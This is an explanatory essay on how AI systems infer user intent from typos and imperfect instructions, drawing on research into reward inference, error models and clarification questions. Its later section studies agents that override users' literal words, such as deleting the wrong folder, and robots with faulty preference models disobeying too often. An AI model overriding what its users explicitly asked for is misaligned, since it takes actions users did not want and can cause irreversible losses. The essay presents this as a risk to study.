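This is the formula for inferring a request from a message, with the human's action in place of the message. In the paper's example, the goal is a number θ between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose all values of θ are initially equally likely, and the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is above 2/3. Two staples therefore imply that θ is below 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 75 on average, compared with 50 for the mixture, so the robot makes staples.

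The paper proves that there is always a best way to play in which the robot's choice depends only on the state of the world and its belief about the goal. This formalizes the idea that text should matter only as evidence of the user's goal. For a chatbot, it implies that if two spellings of a message lead to the same belief in the same situation, answering them differently gains nothing.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, extend the idea to goals that people write down. A robot's designer writes a reward function, which is a formula for scoring the robot's behavior. Instead of treating the formula as the goal itself, the robot treats it as evidence of what the designer wants:

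P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how well the behavior produced by the written reward would serve the true goal in the environment the designer had in mind. A higher β means the robot assumes the designer is better at writing rewards.

Suppose the designer considered only grass and dirt paths, and the robot later encounters lava. Any score for lava would have produced the same behavior on grass and dirt, so the written reward is no evidence that lava is safe. In simulations, a robot that reasoned this way and planned for the worst case avoided lava that a robot following the reward as written crossed. But this caution would also make it avoid good things the designer hadn't mentioned, such as a pot of gold. Similarly, a chatbot that treated every unfamiliar word as suspect would keep questioning people with rare names.

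Typos can cause a problem when researchers apply this approach to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* warns that the probabilities a language model assigns to text often depend on irrelevant features such as typos and length. If a system used those probabilities directly, a typo could distort its belief about what the user wants, and it might then seem to ignore the user's intent when it had actually misjudged it. The paper's method instead has a language model rate how well each possible intent fits the conversation.

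### When the error model is wrong

All of these systems need an error model, an assumption about how people make mistakes. In the staples example, if the robot assumes that the human sometimes picks one of the three options at random, two staples are weaker evidence of the goal. If it assumes that more than five-sixths of the choices are random, it ignores the human and makes 50 of each item. If it assumes that none are, it makes 90 staples even when the human picked the first two by accident. In the 2016 paper's navigation experiments, the robot did best when it expected the human to be neither random nor perfect.

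The kind of error people make matters as well as the rate. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed a robot's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk toward a small reward because they haven't noticed a larger one farther away. A robot that assumes people make only random mistakes would conclude that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

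Autocorrect could mislead a chatbot in a similar way. The error model in *Inverse Reward Design* treats errors as independent, but a phone may make the same substitution every time. Suppose a single mention of "hydroxyzine" multiplies the odds that the patient means that drug rather than hydralazine by four. A chatbot that assumes independent errors would multiply the odds by 64 after three mentions. If the phone always makes the same change, three mentions are no stronger evidence than one. Repetition is therefore weak evidence of which drug this patient means, though it was good evidence that the writer of the article about jet engines meant "engines".

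A system can also be wrong about what the person could have said. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, this error leads a robot to infer the opposite of the person's true goal. If a phone changes "hydralazine" to another word every time a patient types it, the patient can't easily send that word. A chatbot that doesn't account for this would treat the word's absence as evidence that the patient means something else.

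It is uncertain how much these mistakes matter in general. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of human behavior can cause an arbitrarily large error about the person's goal. But their worst cases use errors chosen to do as much damage as possible. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error about the goal is at most proportional to the error in the model. This second result seems more relevant to ordinary typos, which aren't meant to mislead. Even so, two drug names can differ by only a letter or two, so a small mistake about how someone types can occasionally have serious consequences.

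### Whether handling typos shows a deeper ability

The best reason to think that handling typos reflects a broader ability to infer intent is that it often takes more than knowledge of spelling. Recognizing Marie Curie in "Mary Curry" takes knowledge of the world. Translation models also became more robust to typos, apparently without anyone aiming for this, which suggests that the ability comes with learning language in general. The formula for inferring what someone wants also has the same form whether the evidence is a misspelled word or a badly written goal.

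Typos are an especially easy case because each usually has one recoverable original. A patient who types "hydrolyzine" knows which drug they mean and can confirm it immediately. A designer who forgot about lava when writing a reward function had no score for it in mind, but could have given one if asked. Someone who asks which of two jobs to take may want both more money and more free time, without having decided which matters more. The model may then have no settled goal to recover, and asking "Which do you prefer?" may not produce one.

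A model can also learn to repair typos from the many misspellings in its training text, without learning much about how people's goals conflict. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centered language model, says that an earlier version almost always recovered the intent of questions with corrupted wording. The exception was when one real word had replaced another, which is also when spelling helps least.

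Jais 3 is meant to work out which question the user intended and answer it, or to ask if it can't tell. Its developers trained it on 10,000 prompts with ambiguous misspellings, separately from the prompts whose meaning was recoverable. This suggests that they didn't expect learning to repair text to teach the model by itself when to ask.

Results from other models also suggest that a model can handle typos well without reliably asking about missing details. GPT-5.2 loses little accuracy to ordinary typos, but it asked a question in only about half of the office tasks with important details missing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. These agents didn't adjust well to when a question would help, though asking less isn't always a mistake.

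*AssistanceZero* (2025) proposes a more direct way to teach models to deal with unclear goals. A language model would help a simulated user over several messages without being told the user's full goal, and another model would score the result against that goal. Asking a useful question would then raise the model's reward. In tests so far, which involved building structures in Minecraft, the approach produced better assistants than methods similar to ordinary chatbot training.

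Handling typos well is only weak evidence that a model can work out what people want in harder cases. Failing to handle them would be stronger evidence that it can't, since a model that can't recover "Prize" from "Przie" is unlikely to do well with a vague request. A better test would use requests that are spelled correctly but incomplete, and compare the model's guesses with what the users later say they wanted.

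### Overriding users who meant what they typed

A system that acts on inferred intent must be able to depart from the user's exact words, so it will sometimes do so when the user meant them literally. Suppose someone accidentally creates a folder called "reprots" next to the real "reports" folder, then tells an agent to delete "reprots". An agent that corrects the spelling will delete the wrong folder.

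*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the trade-off between following orders literally and acting on inferred intent. It traces the idea of acting on intent back to "Do What I Mean", software from 1970 that automatically corrected programmers' errors. It proves that a robot with an accurate model of the human does at least as well on average by acting on inferred preferences as by following orders literally, and can do better if the human sometimes gives poor orders.

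That advantage can disappear when the robot's model of the human's preferences is wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model left out things the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Including irrelevant things did less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still performed better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

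They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys every order at first and checks whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the robot keeps obeying. A chatbot could similarly track how often a user rejects its corrections, and correct that user less if the rejections are frequent.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the risk of reading too much into what people do. Some people act only to achieve their goal, while others also choose their actions to teach the robot what the goal is. A "literal" robot assumes that people aren't teaching, and a "pedagogic" robot assumes that they are. The four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

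1. A teaching human with a pedagogic robot
2. A teaching human with a literal robot
3. A non-teaching human with a literal robot
4. A non-teaching human with a pedagogic robot

The proof starts from the fact that the robot does best when its assumption about the human is correct. The pedagogic robot therefore does better with a teaching human, and the literal robot does better with a non-teaching one. With a literal robot, a teaching human does at least as well as a non-teaching one by definition. So a robot that wrongly assumes someone is teaching does no better than one that wrongly assumes they aren't. In data from 60 people, the literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though that difference could be chance. Milli and Dragan suspect the reason is that people vary in how much they teach.

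The literal robot still allows for random mistakes, so this is no reason to take "Przie" at face value. It does suggest that a chatbot should correct obvious slips but be slow to read hidden meaning into unusual wording. If a user asks an agent to delete "reprots", the word looks like a typo, but the existence of a folder with that exact name is strong evidence that the user meant what they typed. Because a deletion can be hard to undo, the agent should ask before deleting "reports" instead.
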